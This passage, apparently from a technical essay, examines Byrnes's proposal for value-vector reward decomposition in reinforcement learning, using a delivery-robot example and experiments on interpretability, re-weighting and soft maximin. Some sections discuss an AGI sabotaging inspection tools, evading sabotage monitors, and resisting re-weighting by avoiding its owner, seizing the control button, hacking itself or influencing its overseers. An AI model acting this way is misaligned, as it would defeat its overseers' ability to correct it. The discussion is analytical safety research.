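Iᵢ(s) = ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here a is the action the policy selects, Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, and ∇ₐ gives the slope of the value as the action changes. Since the total is a weighted sum, everything except component i cancels out:

Iᵢ(s) = |wᵢ| · ‖∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖

A component's influence is thus its weight times the steepness of its value estimate, regardless of how large the estimate is. Suppose the delivery robot is choosing its speed v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one component is a fixed fee worth 100 at any speed. This is by far the largest entry in the value vector, but its slope is zero, so it has no influence. Its bar in a reward difference explanation would also be zero.

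Now suppose the parcel component is 10 − 10(v − 1)², which is highest at full speed, and the energy component is −v², which is highest at a standstill. At v = 0.5, their slopes are +10 and −1, so parcels have about 91 percent of the influence and energy has 9 percent, and the robot should speed up.

The simplified metric is less informative once the robot has found its best speed, which is about 0.91. Removing the energy component would raise the best speed by only 0.09, to 1, while removing the parcel component would lower it by 0.91, to 0. Parcels therefore still matter ten times as much by the ideal measure. But the two components' slopes must cancel out at the best speed. They are +1.8 and −1.8, so the metric gives each component half the influence. It measures the size of each component's slope at the current action, which is not always the same as how much the choice depends on that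 component.

### What SAC-D's designers found

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted these shares over time for a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The component for moving forward had the most influence almost throughout. The penalty for falling overtook it twice, first when the robot was about to fall into a pit and again when it could no longer move forward and stood still. They concluded from the second case that the robot preferred standing to falling, and suggested that it might need more exploration to get past the obstacle.

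The penalty also caused trouble early in training. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks, so it learns about falling first. At this stage the penalty had much more influence than forward progress, and the robot predicted almost no progress. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robots made significantly more progress early on. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible chart, because the researchers acted on the explanation and the robots' behaviour changed as expected.

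In the spacecraft task, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different learning method and a different measure, so it probably comes from the way the task rewards the agent.

After touchdown, the critic's prediction for the landing reward stayed flat when it should have changed. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so the critic had no information about how much time had passed. The predictions improved markedly after the researchers added an observation that measures the time since the spacecraft stopped moving.

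The other fault was in the agent's estimate of the crash penalty. The penalty can only be zero or negative, but once the agent had learned to land, the estimate fluctuated around zero and was sometimes positive. Taken literally, a positive estimate would mean that the agent expected a reward for crashing. MacGlashan and colleagues constrained the estimate to stay negative, which made it easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned to land. Evidently, an error in an estimate can be harmless to the agent's behaviour and still mislead someone who uses the estimate to explain that behaviour.

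### What people learn from the bars

The engineers in these examples knew how the agents worked. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether component values also help people without training in AI in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each participant watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent had six reward components, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

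The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The control group saw only the game and the score. The second group also saw the component values as bars, and the third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation provided to their group. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

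Only participants who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar difference with saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars helped participants reach particular insights about the agent. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight participants who noticed a fault that the researchers called paranoia had also seen them. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, although it attacked friends only when it had no other choice. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values reflected the random attacks on friends that it made while exploring during training. The bars were accurate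 for the agent while it was exploring, but participants watched it after it had stopped. Saliency maps were better for noticing other things, such as how the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to be destroyed.

No group, however, got better at predicting the agent's next action over the 14 decisions. At one decision, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent's choice depended on its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people need different explanations in different situations and that too much information can be a burden.

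In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people to work out agents' priorities. One study used four agents that drove on a simulated highway and differed in how much reward they got for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. The other used three Pacman agents that preferred normal pills, power pills or ghosts. Both studies had four conditions, in which participants saw either situations the agent met frequently or situations in which its choice mattered most, with or without bars showing the component values.

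The bars helped participants identify the agents' priorities. Selecting important situations helped in Pacman, though less than the bars did, and combining the two was useful when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

These results favour component values, with two qualifications. The bars came from separate Q-learners, and Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the component values of such agents misleading. Septon and colleagues also decided what each Pacman agent preferred partly from its value estimates, so participants with the bars could see some of the information that determined the correct answer.

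*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested explanations that came from a world model, a learned simulation of the environment, rather than from value vectors. In a randomized study, 37 participants received these explanations and 33 received none. The study tested whether people could identify which features of an agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected action.

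Together, the studies by Anderson and Septon suggest that component values help people describe what an agent values. They provide much less evidence that people can then predict what it will do.

### How far the claim holds

Byrnes's claim is strongest as an account of which rewards counted towards a choice. If the estimates are correct and the agent chooses by their weighted sum, the entries contain everything that decided the comparison, including every reward that influenced it, however distant.

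The estimates may be wrong. The positive crash estimates were easy to spot because everyone knew that the true value could not be positive, but an estimate of −5 that should be −50 has the right sign and looks reasonable. A designer can compare predictions with the rewards the agent later receives, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, but only for actions the agent takes. The designer can't check the prediction for a plan that nobody wants the agent to try even once. MacGlashan and colleagues warned that value estimates represent an agent's beliefs and are not ground truth.

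The claim also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. SAC-D trains its actor on the critic's estimates, so the two are closely linked. Other methods train the actor on observed returns, which weakens the link, and MacGlashan and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Such an actor could learn to polish the robot's casing because good tips followed, while the critic still predicted no benefit from polishing. Many of these agents also have a critic that rates only states, so a person using it to compare two actions in the same state must predict where each would lead.

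Even a perfect critic's estimates explain only how the agent ranked the options it considered. The part of the agent that proposes options has already left out nearly all the others. If a robot never considers asking a customer for directions, no entry in the value vector shows why. The robot learned which options to propose from past rewards, possibly from a reward component that no longer matters, whereas the value vector predicts future rewards.

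A more basic limitation is that a component's name identifies a reward but not how the agent will get it. The delivery robot could also increase its tips by refusing to hand over parcels until customers pay. If it then delivers one fewer parcel and earns two more in tips, its vector is (4, 7), the same as for polishing. In both cases, the owner could tell from the vector that the robot is after tips, but not what it will do to get them.

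Byrnes's own example has the same difficulty. Sabotaging the inspection tools and making a harmless improvement could both help an AGI carry out yesterday's command, and both would then have a high value for that component. A separate component for obeying human norms might distinguish them, but only if the designer had included it before training and the agent had learned from experience to estimate it accurately for this kind of plan. An output that monitors for sabotage would have to meet the same conditions.

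A component's name also doesn't show what information its value estimate relies on. Lu and colleagues examined a Gopher agent whose components had labels from the start. In their saliency maps, the value estimate for filling holes focused on the scoreboard, where the points appear after a hole is filled. Saliency maps can be misleading too, so this is not conclusive. But an estimate that relies on the scoreboard could be accurate during ordinary play and wrong if the scoreboard were covered.

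Byrnes acknowledged that this kind of problem becomes more serious as agents become more capable. He imagined a very powerful AGI with a plan that, according to its value estimates, would almost certainly not violate human norms. Whether people could trust that estimate, he wrote, is essentially the question of inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a system's learned motivations match the rewards used to shape them. A value vector cannot settle this question, because the system learned the estimates from the same rewards and they can fail in the same way. For instance, the system might have learned to predict complaints instead of norm violations, which would make a secret violation look safe.

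Byrnes wanted only a reward system that was "less than totally useless" for interpretability. The value vector meets that standard because it has helped researchers find faults in small agents that they would have missed by looking only at the total value. None of the experiments here used an agent that could make a dangerous plan, so none tested whether the value vector could expose one.

### What a multi-goal policy reveals

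With a multi-goal policy, the owner can instead learn how the agent's choices depend on its goal or weights. The owner knows the goal or weights because they supplied them, and can change them while keeping the situation the same to see what the agent does. For example, when parcels and tips count equally, the delivery robot drives to B, which brings (5, 5). When only parcels count, it drives to A and takes route a2, which brings (9, −2). By trying more weights, the owner could find that the robot switches from B to a2 when parcels have about 64 percent of the weight.

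This experiment shows what the robot's behaviour depends on without requiring accurate value estimates. It also tests whether the policy uses the request. One version of D3PO's simulated humanoid ignored the weights it was given, so someone who read only the request would have been wrong about what it was pursuing.

But the experiment does not explain an individual choice. Suppose the owner asks for equal weights and the robot starts to polish its casing. The request does not explain how polishing affects parcels or tips. The owner could get a clue by repeating the morning with other weights to see whether the robot still polishes, although with many components this could take many trials, and each would show what the robot does under a different request. A value vector gives the predicted effects under the actual request without further trials, in this case −1 for parcels and +2 for tips.

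A goal-conditioned agent's values do not fill this gap, because each value assumes the agent pursues a different goal. A weight-conditioned agent with a value vector, such as D3PO, can provide both kinds of information. Its owner can vary the requested weights to see how the behaviour changes, and can read the critic's prediction for each component under the weights in use.

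## Changing what an agent pursues by re-weighting its values

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes's second complaint about ordinary agents was that changing their aims takes too long. He doubted that anyone could train an early AGI in less than a year, so retraining from scratch would not be an acceptable way to fix a mistake in the reward. People could correct the reward and let the agent keep learning, but its motives would improve only gradually, and something could go wrong in the meantime. He compared the need for quick correction to steering a car, whose wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

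His argument for the value vector can be set out in four steps:

1. When the agent considers several options, it takes the one with the highest total value.
2. The total is a known function of the value vector, such as a weighted sum, and people can edit that function.
3. Editing it changes the total of every option at once, however far the option is from the reward.
4. The agent's choices therefore change immediately, without further training.

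Step 3 is simple arithmetic, but Step 1 is true of only some agents. The conclusion is that the agent will choose by the new weights, though it may not choose well by them.

### How slowly a changed reward spreads

Byrnes illustrated the delay with a person who suddenly stops getting any pleasure from being admired. At first the person keeps telling jokes to friends. After a few jokes bring no satisfaction, the person stops joking, and later perhaps stops meeting those friends. The person might take much longer to give up watching football, because they never realized that the habit began as a way to fit in.

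The same thing happens in temporal-difference learning. Suppose the delivery robot works a five-step shift and its only reward is 6 in tips at the end. γ is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the robot has learned the correct value of 6 for each step. The owner now stops rewarding tips, and the robot keeps working the same shift. With each shift, the estimate for the last step loses a tenth of its value, while every earlier estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the one after it. After 10 shifts the last estimate has fallen to 2.1, but the first is still 5.99. After 50 shifts the last is 0.03 and the first is 2.6. Methods that learn from longer stretches of experience would adjust faster, but they would still have to learn the change.

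With a value vector, the owner changes the weight on tips from 1 to 0, which brings all five totals to 0 before the next shift begins. The tips entry stays at 6, which is still a correct prediction of the tips the robot will receive.

### Re-weighting the delivery robot

The robot's choice between districts A and B shows what this does to its behaviour. Under the original policy, the value vectors are (5, 5) for driving to B and (2, 6) for driving to A. The owner changes the weights, and the robot compares the totals again:

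| What counts | Total for A | Total for B | What the robot does | Result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 8 | 10 | Drives to B | 10 | 10 |
| Only tips | 6 | 5 | Drives to A, takes a1 | 6 | 6 |
| Only parcels | 2 | 5 | Drives to B | 5 | 9 |

Re-weighting works as Byrnes hoped when only tips count, but it fails when only parcels count, because the estimate for A is still based on taking route a1. If the robot started in A, it would compare the two routes directly and take a2, but at the depot it can't tell this from the vector for A.

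The failure matters only if the weights move far enough. If the two weights add up to 1, the old vectors still lead to the best plan as long as parcels have less than about 64 percent of the weight. Beyond that point the robot's loss grows, reaching 4 parcels when parcels have all the weight.

Further learning corrects the mistake. An update for driving to A now uses a2 as the next action, so the parcel entry moves from 2 towards 9. With a step size of 0.1, it passes 5 on the sixth update, and the robot then prefers A. The robot needs either six drives to A or a stored record of one drive to replay. So re-weighting removes the wait for the old reward to fade from the estimates, but the robot may still take time to discover the best way to earn the new one.

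### Why the first step cannot make things worse

If the value vectors are exact, the re-weighted agent does at least as well as the old policy under the new weights. This is the guarantee of generalized policy improvement for an agent with only one stored policy. The agent can always take the old policy's action, so at every step it chooses a different action only if that action scores at least as high.

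The parcels-only robot just meets this guarantee because it delivers 5 parcels, the same number as the old policy. The guarantee gives no information about the best policy for the new weights. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists this among the limits of SAC-D. The component predictions hold under the single policy the agent has learned, so a designer can't use them to predict what will happen once the agent has re-optimized for other weights.

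Learned vectors also contain errors, and new weights can magnify them. If a component's weight rises from 0.01 to 1, an error in its estimate counts a hundred times as much. The designer may never have noticed the error, because at the old weight it had almost no effect on the agent's behavior.

### Experiments with changed weights

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that keeps one set of successor features when its reward changes. This agent is closer to Byrnes's proposal than the one used by Barreto and colleagues, which stored a new policy for every task. Lehnert's agent had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. When the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, its performance dropped much less than that of an otherwise identical agent with a single value for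 each action.

In a harder test, the goal moved from one corner of the grid to the next. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, and the other agent averaged 99.5. However, after each change, both agents went back to moving almost completely at random, then gradually made fewer random moves. When Lehnert and colleagues instead kept the share of random moves at 30 percent throughout, the agent with successor features learned to reach the first corner but hit the 200-step limit when the goal moved to the others. Its estimates still described walks to the first corner. The researchers concluded that successor features learned for one policy can serve only as a starting point in the search for another.

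This agent also had to work out the new weights from the rewards it found. Byrnes's agent would receive them from a person, which would remove part of the difficulty, but the dependence on the old policy would remain.

A more discouraging result comes from *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016), which trained agents to play scenarios based on the video game Doom. For each action, the agent predicted how its ammunition, health and number of kills would change over several intervals, the longest just under four seconds. It then took the action whose predicted changes had the highest weighted sum. One agent trained only with weights of 0.5 on ammunition, 0.5 on health and 1 on kills. With those weights, it ended its episodes with an average health of 97.0 and 33.6 kills. When only health had a positive weight, it ended with a health of 2.7, and when only kills did, it made just 11.5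 kills.

In both cases the agent would have done far better by ignoring the new instructions. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which requires exact estimates of the whole return, because the agent used learned predictions that covered only the next four seconds. The result is also hard to apply to Byrnes's proposal because the network received the weights as an input. This agent had only ever seen one setting of the weights, so new ones could distort its predictions. SAC-D's critic does not take the weights as an input and would not have that problem. Still, the experiment shows how badly re-weighting can go when the predictions are wrong.

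### The policy that has not changed

So far the robot has compared every option. If an agent instead uses a separate policy to propose options, new weights change how the agent compares the options but not which options the policy proposes.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy has learned to propose B almost always and A with a probability of 0.01. The owner then decides that only tips count, which makes A the better choice. If the robot samples ten independent proposals each morning, the probability that A is among them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. On the other mornings it drives to B, although its critic would have scored A higher. It averages 5.1 in tips per day, while A would earn 6. It would need about 300 proposals to have a 95 percent chance of considering A.

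Byrnes knew that the policy would lag behind and considered whether this mattered for safety. He argued that the old habits would still come to mind, but the agent would find them unappealing and reject them. He allowed that it might sometimes act out of habit without thinking, but he thought that AGIs are only really dangerous when they come up with clever new ideas, and that this kind of planning would almost certainly consult the value estimates.

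The reply works better for stopping an agent than for redirecting it, because the critic can stop an old behaviour by giving it a low score but can select a new one only if the policy proposes it. Even stopping requires the policy to propose an alternative. Suppose polishing the casing before work gives the robot (4, 7) and leaving at once gives (5, 5). If the owner sets the weight on tips to 0, leaving wins by 5 to 4. But if the policy proposes polishing 99 percent of the time, all ten proposals will be to polish about nine times in ten, and the robot will polish because it has no other option to compare. A designer could prevent this by always adding a safe default to the list, such as waiting for instructions, or by rejecting any proposal whose total falls below a fixed level.

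Many actor-critic agents with a value vector don't consult their critic when they act, so Byrnes's later claim that any such agent can be steered immediately is too broad. One example is SAC-D, whose policy network, as MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, gives an average action and a spread for every state. The agent draws its action at random from that range during training and takes the average in evaluation. The critic only helps to train the actor, so changing the weights of a finished SAC-D agent with training switched off would not change its behaviour.

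The designer could resume training with the new weights. Since the weights enter the actor's update directly, the actor would start learning from the new total at the next step, even from stored experience. This saves the time an ordinary critic would need to unlearn the old reward, but the actor still has to be trained. For an immediate effect, the designer could have the actor propose several actions and let the critic choose. That would turn SAC-D into the kind of agent Byrnes had in mind, and it would depend in the same way on what the actor proposes.

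### Changing the weights during training

MacGlashan and colleagues used re-weighting to control an agent that was still learning. They gradually raised the weight of the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 for their two-legged robot on the obstacle course. The weight came close to 1 only after about a million training steps.

The value vector makes this convenient. In an ordinary agent, changing the penalty's weight also changes the quantity that the critic has to predict, so the critic's target would keep changing for most of the training. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the weights in SAC-D can vary without changing the prediction targets. The critic can therefore learn to predict the full penalty for falls from the start, while the penalty still has almost no influence on the actor.

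MacGlashan and colleagues measured the resulting gain in forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps of ten trials. Their influence measurements also showed that, with the schedule, forward progress dominated the actor's choices from early on. The schedule only sped up learning, since SAC-D eventually learned a good policy on this course without it.

This is the most direct evidence that designers can usefully steer an agent through the weights on its value vector. It does not test Byrnes's steering wheel, because the weight changed slowly while the actor kept learning, so the policy never had to adapt to a sudden change of aims.

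### Would a planning agent adapt anyway?

A commenter objected that the delay Byrnes described affects only model-free agents, which learn values or a policy directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. When the reward changes, it can predict that its old plans will no longer lead to reward and choose others at once. Byrnes replied that "model-free" and "model-based" both cover many different designs.

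Experiments support his caution. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test in which the reward changes in only one place. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The agent can finish in one of two places, with rewards of 4 and 2, and learns to go to the first from nearly everywhere. The researchers then lower the first reward to 1. For a while, the agent trains only in a small zone around the first place, and it can't leave that zone without finishing. An agent that makes full use of its model should learn from this to go to the second place, even from areas it hasn't revisited.

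MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, adapted much better than a model-free agent but fell well short of the ideal, even on the simple task of driving a car up a hill. Wan and colleagues tested two other well-known model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated two-jointed arm, and neither adapted.

Wan and colleagues identified four causes:

- Some agents update values only for the states they are currently visiting, so the values everywhere else remain out of date.
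- Some models predict several steps ahead in one go, and these predictions assume that the agent will behave as it did before.
- An agent that learns from a large store of old experience keeps relearning the old reward.
- An agent that deletes its old experience forgets what its neural network had learned about the places it no longer visits.

They demonstrated the first two with agents simple enough to store everything in tables. Three model-based agents learned the original task about equally fast, but only one changed its plans correctly after the reward changed. That agent predicted a single step at a time and updated the values of states picked at random from the whole environment.

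The last two causes arise because the agent has to discover the new reward itself instead of getting it from a person. They can also be partly fixed. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) gave agents a memory that discards old experience only near the change, which allowed PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a third agent to adapt to local changes in reward.

Re-weighting alone would also fail this test. Suppose each finishing place is a reward component. From most of the environment, the old policy goes to the first place, so the entry for the second is zero. The entry stays zero even for a single step towards the second place, because it is calculated as if the agent then follows the old policy and turns back. After the owner cuts the weight on the first component to a quarter, the agent still goes to the first place and collects 1. It collects 2 only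 where the old policy already led to the second place, or would do so after one more step. This is the parcels-only robot's mistake on a larger scale, and the table-based agent that adapted did not make it.

The commenter is therefore right about an agent that has an accurate model, knows the new reward and recalculates its plans all the way to the end. Such an agent has less need of a value vector and would find route a2. But planners like MuZero look ahead a limited number of steps and use a learned value for whatever comes after. An ordinary value still includes the old reward, while a value vector lets the planner apply the new weights to those later steps too. Planning also partly makes up for the weakness of re-weighting. The delivery robot only has to look two steps ahead, to the drive and then the route, to see the 9 parcels. This combination is close to what Byrnes has in mind. In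 *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes the AGI he expects as a kind of actor-critic model-based agent that has more in common with MuZero than with language models.

### Only what the designer has separated

A person can only re-weight components that the designer separated in advance. If the delivery robot's reward for tips combines cash and gifts, its owner can't later reduce the weight on gifts alone. The owner also can't use the weights to stop one way of earning tips and keep the others. Setting the weight on tips to 0 removes the robot's incentive to withhold parcels until customers pay, but also its incentive to be polite.

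*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that the same limitation restricts the use of successor features for arbitrary rewards. A designer can prepare the agent for some changes by including an output with a weight of zero, such as one for kilometres driven, but has to think of it beforehand. Introducing a completely new component would require adding an output and training it, so the change would no longer be immediate.

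Planning agents have this problem too. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, explain that Dreamer-type agents learn to predict the reward along with everything else. These agents represent the world internally as numbers that people can't interpret, so nobody can write a new reward in terms of that representation. To change the task, a designer usually has to train a new reward predictor.

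Their solution is to have the model also estimate a few properties that people understand, and to calculate the reward from these alone. In a grid world, the properties could be the agent's row and column, and the reward could be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the goal's row and 0.8 that it is in the goal's column, the predicted reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The designer can move the goal by changing the row and column used to calculate the reward. The agent can then plan for the new goal without further learning, or train a new policy inside its model without acting in the real environment.

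This allows much larger changes than new weights do, because any function of the properties can serve as the reward. But the user still has to supply the list of properties. The model also has to learn what they mean, which Tamassia and colleagues name as the main weakness. If the model confuses two places, a new reward for one can send the agent to the other. Training on the task's rewards alone may not prevent this, so the designer may have to give the model the true properties during training. A wrongly learned component of a value vector would misdirect an agent in the same way.

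### Changing the goal of a multi-goal policy

With a multi-goal policy, the owner changes the goal or the weights in the policy's input. The effect is as immediate as with re-weighting, and it applies directly to the actions. An actor that has learned to drive to B when the weights are equal and to A when only tips count will switch as soon as its input changes. It doesn't need a critic when it acts, and there are no old proposals to wait for. If its training included days when only parcels counted, it may also have learned to take route a2, which re-weighting the old vectors could not reveal.

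The condition is that the training must have covered goals like the new one. The Doom experiments tested this by comparing the agent trained with fixed weights with two others, which received random weights for each episode. One drew each weight from between 0 and 1 and the other from between −1 and 1. The table shows the most relevant result for each goal at the end of an episode:

| Weights on ammunition, health and kills | Result | Fixed weights | Random, 0 to 1 | Random, −1 to 1 |
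|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| 1, 1, −1 | Health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The goal in the last row is a pacifist agent that saves its ammunition, stays healthy and avoids killing. All three agents killed almost nothing, but only the one trained with negative weights stayed healthy. The agent trained with weights between 0 and 1 could maximize health when only health counted. But it had never trained with a negative weight, and when given one, it did hardly better than the agent trained for a single goal.

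Training for more goals lowered performance on the original task. The agent with the widest range of training goals made 28.9 kills, compared with 33.6 for the specialist. The agents in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* choose actions by their predictions and have no separate actor, so the experiment does not test how an actor would respond to new goals. It does show why the range of training goals matters. This is a difficulty for safety because people may want to change an agent's goal in response to something they did not foresee, and the new goal may fall outside that range.

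### When the agent would rather keep its weights

Re-weighting an agent's values is of little use if the agent can interfere with it. Suppose the delivery robot counts parcels and tips equally, and learns that from tomorrow its owner will count only tips. After the change it would drive to A every day and get (2, 6). By today's weights this is worth 8, while continuing as before is worth 10. If the robot evaluates the future by its present weights, it has a reason to prevent the change, for example by staying away from the owner.

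A commenter raised this objection with Byrnes in a later discussion. The commenter argued that an AGI could foresee what new weights would do to its current aims, even if it had never experienced such a change and so had not learned to value it negatively. Similarly, a video game agent that wants to win will avoid a powerful new enemy, even if no such enemy has ever beaten it, because it can foresee that losing the fight means losing the game. The commenter concluded that the AGI would resist most changes and welcome the few that helped it achieve what it already wanted.

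Byrnes conceded that an AGI with preferences about the consequences of its actions would definitely want to seize control of the button, other things being equal. He added that he had no good plan for using immediate steering to make AGI safe, and had described it in case someone else thought of one.

The objection doesn't apply to the agents in these experiments. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the weights of their walking robots throughout training, but the robots couldn't observe or affect them. The robots' value estimates were also calculated as if the current policy would continue. To resist re-weighting, an agent needs a model of the world that includes the people who set its weights, and it has to connect their actions with its own later behaviour. People would expect an AGI to have these abilities.

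Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers ways an AGI might stop training from changing what it wants, including deliberately avoiding certain experiences and hacking into itself. It also examines the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving the goals they have. Re-weighting makes avoiding experiences less effective, since the weights change without any new experience. An agent that can alter its own software, or influence the people who set the weights, could still resist. Changing the goal input of a multi-goal policy gives no better protection, because such an agent could also try to control that input.

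## Combining values by minimums, thresholds and priorities

With weights, a large enough gain on one component can make up for any loss on another. If the parcel component has enough weight, the delivery robot accepts customer complaints in return for delivering more parcels. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes mentioned the stricter option of applying a nonlinear function, such as the minimum, to the value vector, so that the agent acts only if the action scores as helpful on every component.

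Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argued in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that when an agent has several objectives, each can limit the excesses of the others. An agent that pursued only human happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, but that plan would score badly on human autonomy. Enough happiness could still outweigh the loss of autonomy under a weighted sum, but not under a minimum.

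### Minimums, priority orders and thresholds

The minimum rule, or maximin, rates each option by the lowest entry in its value vector and picks the option with the highest rating. The delivery robot's three plans are worth (5, 5), (2, 6) and (9, −2) in parcels and tips, so their ratings are 5, 2 and −2, and the robot chooses the first plan and drives to B. The rule can also choose plans outside the convex coverage set. For example, it prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) and (0, 10) because the lowest entry is 4 in the first and 0 in the other two.

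Byrnes's wording goes further, because it can rule out even the best available action if that action harms some component. If doing nothing is worth 0 on every component, the robot should refuse route a2 even when it is the only route open. This veto becomes a problem as components are added, since almost any action does a little harm to something. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas expected that with dozens of objectives, "no action" would win most of the time. Byrnes has elsewhere suggested value vectors with thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. Such vectors might be useful for inspection, but if every entry had a veto, the agent would hardly ever act.

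Under a strict priority order, or lexicographic order, the agent compares its options on the most important component and looks at the next one only to break a tie. With tips ranked first, the robot takes a1, giving up 3 of B's parcels for 1 more in tips. It would give up any number of parcels for any gain in tips. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so the lower-ranked components have almost no effect.

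A threshold makes ties common. The agent treats all values above a threshold T as equally good, so it first compares min(V₁, T) and then chooses the highest V₂ among the options that tie. If tips have first priority with a threshold of 0, both B and a1 pass, and the robot drives to B for its 5 parcels. If no option reaches the threshold, the robot takes whichever comes closest, however few parcels that option delivers.

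### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a compromise between the minimum and the plain sum that would not need a threshold. They transformed each entry of the value vector and then added up the results. Their most successful transformation was

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

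Each additional gain adds less to the score, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. The plan (5, 5) scores ln 6 + ln 6 = 3.58, and (2, 6) scores 3.04. The plan (9, −2) scores 2.30 for its parcels and −6.39 for its tips, a total of −4.09. With −2 in tips, a plan would need more than 21,000 parcels to beat (5, 5). The rule also ranks (4, 4), at 3.22, above both lopsided plans, which score 2.40 each.

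The researchers tested the rule in four small grid worlds from earlier work on agents that avoid side effects. Each agent received one reward for performance and one for safety. They then scored each agent on a third measure, which was hidden from the agent and subtracted points for lasting damage.

In the bottle tasks, an agent has to deliver two bottles. If it carries both at once, then on each tile it has a 10 percent chance of dropping one. In one version it can pick up a dropped bottle, while in the other the bottle breaks. In the door task, the quickest route leaves doors open behind the agent. In the box task, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently.

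The table compares soft maximin with an equally weighted sum and with a threshold on safety. Each cell gives the average score during 5,000 episodes of learning, followed by the score after learning, over 100 trials.

| Task | Sum | Threshold | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48, then 27.42 | 1.81, then 36.00 | 6.54, then 36.00 |
| Doors | −0.47, then 25.00 | 3.87, then 43.00 | 4.38, then 43.00 |
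| Box | −14.97, then −4.00 | 10.76, then 40.00 | −10.29, then 4.36 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76, then 43.70 | 27.09, then 43.63 | 27.99, then 43.64 |

Soft maximin scored higher than the threshold method during learning in three of the four tasks, but by a wide margin only in the breakable bottles task. After learning the box task, it scored 4.36 and the threshold method scored 40, although according to the paper's abstract the two methods reached the same optimal performance. In their workshop paper, Smith and colleagues had reported a score of 11.06 for soft maximin while learning the same task, so the result may depend on details of the set-up.

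The threshold did poorly with breakable bottles because it could leave the agent stuck. An agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and while it is still exploring, any attempt to finish the delivery carries too much risk of a breakage. It therefore stays where it is, because performance doesn't affect its choice until safety has reached the threshold. Under soft maximin, performance always has some effect on the agent's choice.

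To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before soft maximin transformed them. Rounding the safety values to the nearest whole number lowered the score with breakable bottles to 4.08, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39, below the threshold's score. This supports the view that soft maximin learns faster because it responds to small changes in value.

They also proposed using paralysis as a signal for the agent to ask a person what to do. The agent should ask when the nonlinear rule blocks an action it would have chosen using the plain sum, and it has no other usable plan.

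A further experiment compared soft maximin with an earlier rule called MORE, which penalizes losses equally but treats gains differently. MORE adds up −e⁻ˣ for every component x, a term that hardly rises once x is well above zero. The agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile, and collecting either resource used up some of the other. Under both rules the agent alternated between the two resources, whereas an agent using a plain sum settled on one.

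The researchers then added a tile with gold, which the agent didn't need and couldn't use up. When gold was worth as much per step as food, the two agents collected similar amounts. When it was worth 16 times as much, the soft maximin agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the MORE agent spent 40, with a small loss of food and drink. Beyond a certain point, the MORE agent visited the gold tile less often as gold became more valuable.

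### The choice of units

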